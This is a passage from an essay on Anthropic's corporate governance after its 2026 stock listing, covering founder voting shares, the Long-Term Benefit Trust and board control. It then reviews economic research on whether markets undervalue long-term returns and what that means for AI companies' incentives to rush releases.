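Somebody who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so the bidder in the chemical company example could not gain control by buying out the Class A shareholders. Issuing more Class A shares would not change this, because the Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent. Anthropic told investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

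Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide most questions, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member. If the members cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

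Hart and Zingales's reasoning gives some support to this arrangement. The chemical company's shareholder could ignore her conscience because her choice hardly mattered. If the other six founders were each equally likely to vote either way, the seventh founder's vote would decide the result five times in sixteen.

The founders also have far more money at stake than she did. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost each founder around $2 billion, or $400 million if they give away four-fifths of their wealth as promised. They therefore have a personal interest in Anthropic's profits, even though the Class F share pays them nothing.

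Class N shares carry no votes, so large backers do not gain voting power by buying them. Google and Amazon hold these shares, and Zvi notes that the company's public benefit fund will too. The shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Class E shares give employees votes but no profits. According to Zvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many of their own shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most influence to staff who will not keep the money from their shares, although they may still want the shares to rise so that the charity gets more.

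### The trust and the board

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to make up for the weakness of public benefit corporation law. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit when its decisions would have effects far beyond the company.

The trust is meant to have five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust is designed to keep them from having a financial interest in Anthropic.

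The trustees' power lies in choosing directors. At first they chose one director out of five, and their share was to grow to a majority as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. They are also entitled to advance notice of certain important board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. As the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, well before the September 2027 deadline.

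That majority did not last until the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares, the kind venture capital investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The six directors could therefore have split three against three, and the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie.

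Since the listing, the trust has been able to elect a majority of the board, while the founders control the general vote, which fills the remaining seats. The trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill one of its seats, which Zvi calls "trickier" than the others. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations but exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

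The condition on a single seat matters because the trust's majority depends on that seat. On a board of seven, the trust can freely choose three directors, the founders can choose three, and the last needs the approval of both sides. Anthropic accurately describes the trust as electing a majority, but the trustees cannot do so without the founders' approval of the seventh director.

### Who would win an argument over a delay

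Suppose that tests show a new Anthropic model can help criminals break into hospital computers, and that fixing it would take six months and cost billions of dollars in sales.

The structure best protects caution when the chief executive and the board want to delay the release, because public shareholders can do little about it. Shareholders cannot outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. They can sell their shares, but a lower share price does not remove anyone from office. They can sue, but PBC law lets directors put safety ahead of profit.

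The case is harder if Dario Amodei wants to release the model and the trustees want to wait. The trustees cannot order a delay or run the company day to day. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. They would have to persuade their appointees on the board to vote for the delay or a new chief executive. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and ask the new directors to vote.

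They would need four votes out of seven, and the nominating committee could refuse to approve the fourth director. They would also have to act quickly, since Amodei could release the model while they looked for replacements.

Even a trust that managed all this might not prevail. As Zvi reads the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule it, so Amodei could legally defeat the trustees if he kept the support of at least four founders and enough of the staff. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to reverse their board's decision in November 2023, whereas Anthropic's rules provide a formal way to reach a similar outcome.

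Such an override is useful because trustees can make mistakes or fall under somebody's influence, and a company that cannot correct them might be stuck with them for years. The 2023 version of the trust also let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent, a power that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described as a "failsafe" for investors. The required majority was to increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The newer arrangement fits the company's stated aim better because it shifts this power towards founders and employees, which helps to keep outside investors from using it.

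The founders might also want caution while the trustees want to release a model. The founders could then use their three directors to argue for delay and, with the employees, threaten to overrule the trust. Safety at Anthropic therefore depends mostly on what the founders believe and whether the staff agree with them. The trust can question the founders, choose directors who will do the same, and make a reckless decision slower and more public.

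### When the founders leave

The founders' control is meant to end once most of them have gone. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it after another 450 days, or about a year and a half in total. The article reads like a machine translation and mentions other conditions, so the timetable may have exceptions.

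The employees' Class E shares expire when the founders' share does. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors the trust does not choose, and the trust would lose its strongest opponents inside the company. Zvi concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic.

The board will also divide into three groups of about the same size, each elected for three years. Only one group will be up for election each year, so a hostile investor who won every contest would still need two annual meetings to replace most of the board. American companies have largely abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, which is why Anthropic wants it. Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose if the trust lost its Class T share.

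The trust will therefore be strongest when few founders remain, which Zvi expects to happen well after the period Anthropic considers most dangerous. If he is right, the trustees will have the least independent power over the decisions the company created them to supervise.

### What investors accepted

Anthropic bluntly warned investors that, under this arrangement, its leaders might make decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of Class A shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It said it might also delay or abandon business opportunities. According to Protos, it warned that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders, and that buyers of Class A shares could not change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

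Even so, demand was strong. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, but set the price at $83 and offered about a fifth more shares than planned. The sale broke the record for an initial public offering, which SpaceX had set in June. The $1.5 trillion valuation includes shares that employees and others may still receive. Without them, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to 24 Chasa's *„Антропик“ набра рекордните 81,3 млрд. долара при първичното си публично предлагане*.

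Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports that the price rose to $111.50 at the opening and closed at $97.17. By the next evening it had fallen to $88.91. These price changes did not affect how much Anthropic had raised, because investors were trading with one another. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion, after costs, from the public offering and the private sale alongside it.

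Investors will pay a great deal for shares that give them little say. They may have judged that the founders want the company to prosper as much as they do, and the founders' $20 billion holdings make that a reasonable guess. Warnings in a prospectus are also partly defensive, since a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed.

A share price can influence founders even if they cannot be outvoted. Anthropic may want to sell more shares, and a low price would make that expensive. Its staff also hold equity and will notice its daily value. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the company's governance.

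### Who could enforce the mission

Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose, so it has no such beneficiaries, and members of the public who thought the trustees had given up on humanity's long-term benefit would have no standing to sue. Only the company and shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough can enforce the trust agreement, and the trustees may have to resist the interests of both.

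A listing does make it easier for shareholders to sue. Delaware normally requires them to own 2 per cent of a PBC before they can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. For Anthropic that would be more than $20 billion of stock. If the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A charity or a wealthy critic could buy that many and bring a case, but they would still have to persuade a court that the directors had gone beyond any reasonable balance, and judges are reluctant to find that.

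OpenAI is more exposed to outside enforcement than Anthropic because two state attorneys general oversee its nonprofit parent. No public official has comparable authority over Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops described its structure in October 2026. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had complained about this before the listing, arguing that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The prospectus answered part of the complaint by setting out who votes on what, but it could not show whether the trustees can defy shareholders in practice. Nobody has seen the trustees win a dispute with management. Until that happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust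 has had no reason to intervene or is unable to.

### Whether the trustees are independent

The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they depend on the company for much of what they know about its models. A trustee who objects to a release must rely on test results from the company's own staff, unless outside evaluators have also tested the model. One-year terms let the trust replace a weak member quickly, but a trustee who annoys the others can lose the position just as quickly.

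The trust's membership has changed since 2023. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to keep advanced AI under human control, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND research organisation, had left a few months earlier to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Later appointees include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and, in October 2026, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, is the chair.

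Zvi says the result looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic sees the trust's job more broadly, as helping the company balance commercial success with public good, and an economist or a lawyer may be well suited to that. Institutional experience also helps in a boardroom dispute, as OpenAI's directors discovered when they failed to explain their decision. But a trustee who can follow the technical evidence is more likely to know when a chief executive is wrong to insist that a model is safe enough to release.

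### Staff and suppliers keep their leverage

Share classes control formal votes but have little effect on superstakeholders, the staff and suppliers a company cannot replace, who decided the outcome at OpenAI. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people, and rivals would gladly hire many of them. If most of the research staff opposed the trustees, they could threaten to leave even without enough Class E votes to win.

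If the trustees and Dario Amodei disagreed over a dangerous release, Anthropic's employees might side with either. They chose a company that advertises its concern about AI, and many have promised shares to charity, which might incline them towards the trustees. But many joined to work for Amodei, and OpenAI's staff, who had also joined an organisation with a public mission, backed their chief executive.

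Suppliers have gained a stake in Anthropic without gaining votes. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers finance to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on 20 November. Google invested about $10 billion. It had previously agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if certain conditions were met, and the purchase reduced the remaining amount to $10 billion.

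Google has no vote on Anthropic's board, but it could still hurt the company by slowing its supply of chips or withholding that money. Anthropic also buys computing from Amazon and Microsoft, so it is less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023, when one company supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing. But Anthropic must pay most of the bills under these contracts whether or not it uses the computers, so a long pause would cut its income much faster than its costs.

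### Founders are not the public

Limiting investors' power leaves seven people with the largest say over a technology that they describe as potentially catastrophic. The seven chose one another, and voters cannot remove them. Anthropic argues that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who could say no when the mission and commercial pressure collided.

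Many technology companies give their founders extra votes. Supporters say this lets managers plan ahead without worrying about each quarter's share price. Index funds and shareholder-rights campaigners object that nobody can remove a founder who turns out to be wrong, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

Insulation can also protect a company from investors who want it to be more careful. For years, shareholder activists tried to raise concerns about children's safety at the annual meetings of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about the issue, according to The Straits Times. Hart and Zingales would have expected some shareholders to press for safety in this way. Anthropic's structure would block such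 a campaign as effectively as it blocks a takeover by someone who wants faster releases.

Anthropic spreads power more widely than many founder-led companies. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to win a vote at Founder LLC, whereas the SpaceX listing concentrated power in Musk alone. The trust adds people without a financial stake. These arrangements restrain one person's mistakes but work poorly against mistakes that the founders share. The seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, so they are likely to share some.

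### Three other attempts

The London company DeepMind tried to obtain independence after Google bought it in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy and had proposed a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks. The founders had scientific prestige and could have resigned, but Google could refuse because it owned the company and paid for its computers. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, set their terms while several investors were competing to fund them.

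Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and the company dropped that status by May 2024. It did not announce the change, and CNBC reported it only in August 2025. During much of that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The case shows that public benefit status does little to bind a company when the person who controls the company no longer wants that status.

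Delaware law has also made this easier. Since 2020 a simple majority of votes has been enough to give up PBC status unless a company's charter requires more. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, but the directors must propose the change before shareholders can vote on it, so the trust's appointees could stop it. This protects the mission from the founders as well as from investors, unless the founders and employees first use their power to overrule the trust.

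Safe Superintelligence relies instead on a business model that its founders promised would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who voted to dismiss Altman, co-founded the company in June 2024 to build one product, a safe system far more capable than people. By spring 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion without selling anything.

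Anthropic's share classes do not remove the risk of losing customers to a faster rival. A company with no customers avoids that pressure, but it also has no income, so it can wait only as long as its investors keep funding it. The founders' promise also holds only while their plans stay the same. In November 2025 Sutskever said he might reconsider going straight to superintelligence, partly because it could take a long time and partly because he saw value in letting people encounter powerful AI as it develops.

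## Whether markets undervalue distant returns

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but they set the price of its shares, which requires judging profits that may be ten or twenty years away. People who blame markets for rushed technology often say that investors give such profits too little weight. Testing this claim requires some idea of how much weight distant profits deserve.

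### What a distant payment is worth today

A payment due in ten years is worth less than the same payment today, because its owner could have invested the money in the meantime and because the payment may never arrive. Economists express this with the present-value formula:

PV = F / (1 + r)^t

F is the future payment, t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the investor marks the payment down.

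Suppose a project costs 100 now and returns 300 in ten years. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the 300 is worth about 153 today, so the company should go ahead. At 15 per cent it is worth about 74, so the company should refuse. The project breaks even at a rate of about 11.6 per cent. The choice of rate matters much more over longer periods. A payment of 1,000 due in fifty years is worth about 34 today at 7 per cent, and less than 1 at 15 per cent.

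A company that discounts future returns at 15 per cent a year is not necessarily short-sighted. Suppose its investors want 7 per cent a year on a project that cannot fail, but this one has a 7 per cent chance of failing completely in each year. The company then has only a 48 per cent chance of receiving the 300. The discount rate that accounts for both the wait and the risk is almost exactly 15 per cent a year, so the company is right to refuse the project.

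Short-termism means refusing a project that would be worth more than it costs at the correct discount rate. Investors may cause it by discounting future returns too heavily. Managers may also cause it by acting against the company's long-run value, even when investors price the shares correctly. Outsiders seldom know the correct rate, so they cannot tell from a single cancelled project whether the company was short-sighted or thought the project would fail.

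Fast trading is also weak evidence that markets undervalue distant returns. Someone who holds a share for a week can still profit from a factory that will take years to pay off, because the price rises as soon as other investors learn of the plan. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes this point, but also describes how trading could do harm. If it makes prices fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the business, investors may demand a higher return for the extra risk. In the example above, a rise in the discount rate from 7 to 12 per cent would be enough to stop the project.

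### Why managers might cut good projects anyway

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Jeremy Stein (1989) built a model in which managers behave short-sightedly even though investors are never fooled. He used it to show a flaw in how economists had answered managers who complained about the stock market. They had argued that if investors can see through cosmetic profits, sacrificing a good project for a better quarter will only lower the share price, so a manager who cares about the price has no reason to do it.

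In the model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up or down over the years, and a temporary part, which is noise. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for example by cutting customer service and losing some customers later. The first dollar they borrow reduces next year's earnings by a dollar plus a normal return. Each further dollar reduces them by more, because the company has to give up better and better projects. Investors cannot see how much managers have borrowed.

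Managers in the model care about long-run earnings, but also about today's share price, because they might expect a takeover or the company might have to sell new shares to pay for its investments. They therefore inflate this year's earnings up to the point where the damage to next year's earnings outweighs the gain from a higher share price.

Investors expect this and allow for it. Suppose they believe that every company adds $5 million to its earnings. A company that really earned $100 million reports $105 million, and investors correctly subtract $5 million. A manager who refuses to inflate reports $100 million. Investors cannot tell that this manager is honest, so they subtract $5 million anyway and value the company as if it had earned $95 million. (The example ignores the repayment of last year's borrowing.)

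Shareholders would be better off if managers reported honest figures and investors believed them. But if investors believed the figures, every manager would gain by inflating them. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

His formula for the result is:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πa / r]

The left side is how much next year's earnings fall for the last dollar borrowed. On the right, π is the fraction of their shares that managers will sell at today's price, and a is the weight that investors put on this year's earnings in their forecasts. If π is zero, managers stop borrowing when this loss reaches 1 + r, which is best for the company. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and π and a both at 0.1, the formula gives about 1.34, so managers turn down projects returning as much as 34 per cent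 when they should accept anything above 10 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that a modest interest in today's price can distort decisions a great deal.

Stein's argument depends on investors being unable to see when managers raise current earnings at the expense of later ones. Investors can easily identify the cost of a new factory, so managers gain little by cancelling it. Stein expected them to cut long-term investments that accounts don't separate from ordinary operations, such as better service or low prices meant to win customers. This makes short-termism hard to detect, because accounts most clearly record the investments that managers are least likely to cut.

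Stein cited Analog Devices, an American chip maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in young technology companies. By the end of 1984 the subsidiary had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them, and Analog's reported profits did not include their losses. In 1985 a new accounting rule forced Analog to include them. Its yearly investment in young companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while its in-house research spending kept growing quickly. The rule did not change what the young companies were worth, so the fall suggests that managers were protecting reported profit. Alternatively, Analog may have run out of good companies to back.

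The economist Michael Jensen, by contrast, thought market pressure stopped managers from wasting shareholders' money on pet projects. If he was right, managers' complaints about that pressure are self-serving. Both theories predict that companies under pressure will spend less, so to choose between them, researchers need to know whether the lost projects were good ones.

### What executives say they would do

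Surveys can cover spending that company accounts don't show, because researchers can ask managers about it. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 more. Seventy-eight per cent said they would give up some economic value for smooth earnings. Eighty per cent said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if it meant a small loss of value.

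One survey question asked executives to consider a company whose investors require a return of 12 per cent. Near the end of a quarter, the company finds an equally risky project that will return 16 per cent, while stock analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. On average, the executives put the chance that their own company would take the project at 80 per cent if it left earnings at $1.90, and at 59 per cent if it reduced them to $1.80. A company that cared only about long-run value would take the project in both cases.

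Technology companies appeared more sensitive than others. Their executives gave the second case a 51 per cent chance, compared with 61 per cent at other companies, and 90 per cent of them would cut discretionary spending to reach a target.

Many of the executives told the researchers that a small sacrifice of long-term value was justified because missing a target causes worse turmoil. One compared a missed target to a cockroach, since anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds more behind the walls. This is close to Stein's trap, in which investors expect a sound company to find the last few cents somehow and so doubt any company that doesn't.

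It is less clear that the stock market is to blame. Executives from 46 private companies also took part, and 86 per cent of them would cut discretionary spending to reach a target. They put the chance of pursuing the project that misses the target at 63 per cent, hardly more than the 59 per cent at listed companies. They also said that loan conditions were a strong reason to reach earnings targets. With only 46 private companies, the survey could easily miss a moderate difference, but it offers little support for the idea that staying private frees managers from short-term targets.

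Only about one in ten of the executives approached answered, and people may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. However, the researchers suspected that the true figures might be higher, because admitting to a costly habit is unflattering.

### Comparing listed and private companies

Direct comparisons of investment have produced contradictory results. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) used accounting data from 2001 to 2011 to match listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. Their sample contained 2,595 listed and 1,476 private companies. Each year, the private companies added buildings, equipment and other fixed assets worth 6.8 per cent of their total assets, compared with 3.7 per cent for the listed ones.

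Private companies also responded about 4.4 times as strongly as listed ones to new opportunities, which the researchers measured by sales growth. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, a private company typically raised its investment by about 1.2 per cent of its assets, and a listed one by about 0.3 per cent.

These gaps could also have arisen because private owners overinvest or because managers of listed companies are lazy. To separate these explanations from short-termism, Asker and colleagues compared industries in which share prices react strongly to earnings news with industries in which they hardly react. Stein's mechanism should have the largest effect where the reaction is strong. The gap in responsiveness was widest in those industries, and it vanished where prices did not react to earnings. Private companies behaved the same in every industry, so the variation came from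 the listed ones. The researchers also studied companies that listed without raising new money, and found that they invested more in the five years before listing than afterwards.

The evidence is careful, but it comes mostly from smaller companies. The largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities more strongly than private companies. The data also contained no figures for research and development.

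Listed companies' research spending suggests that markets do not undervalue distant returns. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), listed companies made 30 per cent of the sales in an American sample but 45 per cent of the capital investment and 60 per cent of the research and development. They still invested more than private companies after the researchers allowed for size, age and corporate structure. The working paper *Do publicly-traded firms invest myopically?* found that the share of investment going to long-term assets was 7 percentage points higher at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The two probably report the same research project, so they are better treated as one finding.

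Both sides may be right about what they measured. American companies report research spending separately, so investors can see it, and Stein's argument implies that managers therefore gain less by cutting it. The evidence on physical investment is also mixed. One study found that listed producers of natural gas responded more strongly to changes in gas prices than private ones did. Another found no gain in productivity when investors took listed manufacturers private, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stock market had been holding them back.

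The comparison with private companies also needs care for AI. Most larger private companies in the United States have fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling owner usually runs the business. OpenAI is private too, but it depends on outside investors.

### Inventors after a listing

For research-based companies, the quality of new ideas matters more than the amount of equipment. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) studied whether listing on a stock market changes that quality. He compared companies that completed a listing with companies that applied for one and then withdrew. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, since companies may choose to list just after a breakthrough, when their best work is already behind them.

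Companies that withdraw their applications to go public may be weaker, so Bernstein looked for a cause of withdrawal unrelated to their inventions. Companies were much more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index fell during the two months after they applied. Market movements in those two months should not otherwise affect what a company's engineers invent over the next five years, and Bernstein found that Nasdaq movements outside that window had no effect on those inventions.

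He measured quality by how often later patents cited a company's patents. In the five years after listing, this measure fell by about 40 per cent relative to companies that stayed private, while the number of patents did not change. The listed companies seem to have moved towards safer, more conventional research. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a similar pattern in a separate marketing study, in which companies introduced more innovations after listing, but these were far less groundbreaking.

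Impatient shareholders are only one possible cause. *Innovator's Dilemma* (Bernstein, 2017), a later account based on almost 2,000 companies and about 45,000 patents, reported that inventors were about 18 per cent more likely to leave after a listing, and that those who left often started companies. Early employees may leave because they can finally sell their shares. Departures cannot explain why the quality of patents by inventors who stayed fell by 48 per cent. The fall could reflect pressure from shareholders, or a company's decision to use the money it raised by listing to sell what it had already invented.

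Listed companies also bought inventions from others. Acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios over the five years and were better than the ones the companies produced themselves. Bernstein did not conclude that listing harms innovation overall. In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), he pointed out that the prospect of a listing may encourage people to found and finance innovative companies, and that the inventors who leave may do good work elsewhere.

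A listing may even help the companies that need money most. *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, by Acharya and Xu, compared listed and private companies. In industries that rely on outside finance, the listed companies produced more, better and more novel patents. In industries that could pay for research out of their own income, listing brought no significant advantage. AI companies need outside finance, so for them the benefit of raising money may outweigh the drift towards less risky research.

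### Long trials and lost growth

Cancer research provides a different test because the same companies choose between short and long projects. Trials of drugs for advanced cancer can be short because most patients would soon die without an effective treatment. Trials of drugs that prevent cancer or treat it early can take many years. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, 2015) found that companies concentrated on short trials far more than the possible benefit to patients could justify. Publicly funded trials were less concentrated on short projects.

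Budish and his co-authors strengthened their case with evidence from blood cancers, where regulators often accept changes in a patient's blood instead of waiting to see who survives. Companies ran more trials for patients with long life expectancies where regulators allowed these substitutes, which shorten trials. The researchers estimated that the bias against long trials led American cancer patients diagnosed in a single year to lose about 890,000 years of life.

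Impatient investors may be only part of the problem. A company usually files for a patent before testing a drug, and the patent lasts twenty years, so a twelve-year trial leaves eight years of protected sales. The study shows that companies neglect distant benefits, but patent law could cause this even if managers and investors make no mistakes.

Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) estimates the effect of earnings targets on the whole economy. Companies that only just met analysts' forecasts increased their research spending more slowly than companies that just missed, and went on to innovate less. Managers who just missed their targets were paid less, which gave them a reason to cut research spending. Terry built these findings into a model of economic growth and estimated that the pressure slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which would leave the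 economy roughly 2.5 per cent smaller after fifty years. In his model, shareholders still have a sensible reason to keep the targets, because the targets restrain managers who would otherwise spend too freely.

### The case that markets are patient enough

Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago notes in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics have warned about American short-termism since around 1980. If companies had been sacrificing their future all that time, he argues, their profits should eventually have suffered. Instead, corporate profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy.

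Kaplan also looked at venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies and usually have about ten years to return investors' money. If listed companies neglected good long-term projects, these funds could buy them cheaply and earn very high returns year after year. Their returns have been very good in some periods and disappointing in others. Investors still put large sums into them, so many seem willing to wait.

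High profits may partly reflect weak competition, in which case they are poor evidence of how well companies invested. An effect as small as Terry's would also not show up in the national profit figures. Kaplan's argument is therefore strong evidence against a disaster but weak evidence against a modest, persistent loss.

Mark Roe of Harvard Law School reached a similar view in *Missing the Target* (2022). Companies' research spending grew as a share of the American economy during the years when stock trading was said to be making them short-sighted. Investment in buildings and equipment weakened, but it also did so in other rich countries where shareholders put less pressure on managers. Roe notes that investors have placed some of the stock market's highest values on technology companies such as Amazon that spent heavily for years before earning much.

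If short-termism exists, an obvious remedy is to protect directors from shareholders, as Anthropic has done. In *The Myth That Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value* (2013), Lucian Bebchuk, also at Harvard, argued that this also protects managers who are lazy or wrong, and that its supporters had not shown that the benefits outweigh that harm.

Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang then studied about 2,000 campaigns by activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and press it to change. Over the five years after the funds arrived, they found better operating results and no later decline. This counts against the view, held by people who favour protected boards, that such funds raise the share price briefly and leave a weaker company behind. However, activists tend to choose companies that are doing badly, and some of these might have recovered without them. The study also measured only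 financial performance, so it cannot show whether an activist would improve a company's handling of a dangerous technology.

Investors have also financed OpenAI and Anthropic through heavy losses. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, an investor who requires a return of 10 per cent a year and receives no dividends needs the company to be worth about $3.9 trillion after ten years. Investors who pay that price are giving a great deal of weight to distant profits.

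Markets may give distant returns too much weight. A company's high price may reflect investors' patience, but it may also reflect a mistaken forecast. Investors who overrate a company's future will finance projects that they would reject if they valued it correctly.

### Companies owned by foundations

In Denmark and some other European countries, foundations often own controlling stakes in large companies. These foundations are self-governing nonprofits whose charters typically require them to preserve the company and support good causes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28 per cent of the shares and 77 per cent of the votes. A similar foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg.

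*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared Danish companies with different kinds of owner. Foundation-owned companies kept the same owner for longer, changed their managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. Thomsen had earlier found that they were about as profitable as other listed companies, which contradicts a standard expectation in economics that companies without profit-seeking owners will be run inefficiently.

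The comparison can't show how much the foundation contributes. Founders usually give away companies that have already succeeded, and a successful company with little debt would probably survive under other owners. Patience also does not guarantee good judgment. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey considered selling the company, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale, and the trustees dropped it and kept the company. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, a loss that fell heavily on the children's school the trust supports.

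Under its controlling nonprofit foundation, Novo Nordisk worked for decades on the hormone research that led to its diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, but the foundation's patience had limits. Eli Lilly, an American company without a controlling foundation, developed a competing drug through its own long research and overtook Novo Nordisk. In 2025 Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts. The foundation then clashed with the board over how quickly to renew the board's membership, and the chair and most of the independent directors left. The foundation reacted to the company falling behind much as an ordinary large shareholder might.

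The OpenAI Foundation likewise controls OpenAI with a minority stake. The Danish evidence suggests that such an owner can be stable without ruining the business. It is much less informative about safety, because Danish foundations mainly aim to keep their companies prosperous, which seldom requires holding back a profitable product.

### What carries over to AI companies

In Stein's model, the pressure on managers grows with the need to sell new shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need huge sums for computing. The pressure weakens when current earnings are a poor guide to later ones, as they are at a young company whose most important product does not exist yet. In the example above, setting the weight on current earnings to zero reduces the return that managers demand from 34 to 22 per cent. Stein quoted a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current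 earnings—until they turn positive." If the joke is right, Anthropic may feel more pressure once it makes a steady profit. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was only about 3 per cent of its revenue.

Until then, investors look for other signs of future success, such as revenue growth or the release of a more capable model. Stein's argument applies to these signs too. A company that releases a model early to impress investors harms its future prospects if the model later fails in public, and investors who expect every company to hurry will think less of one that doesn't.

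Safety work is also easy to cut because investors cannot easily see it. They can follow a company's data centres and chip contracts, but they cannot easily tell whether staff spent three weeks or three months trying to make a new model misbehave before its release. On Stein's reasoning, managers under pressure would protect spending on data centres and shorten the tests. This is an inference from the theory, since the studies of short-termism measured equipment, patents and drug trials, not safety work.

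A delay alone costs patient investors less. If Anthropic, at a value of $1.5 trillion, postponed all its future profits by six months and lost none of them, its value would fall by about $50 billion at a discount rate of 7 per cent and about $100 billion at 15 per cent. But the company may also permanently lose customers to a rival during a delay. Losing $10 a year for ever costs about $143 in present value at 7 per cent and only $67 at 15 per cent. Patient investors therefore have more reason to fear losing the market, and they may want the company to hurry.

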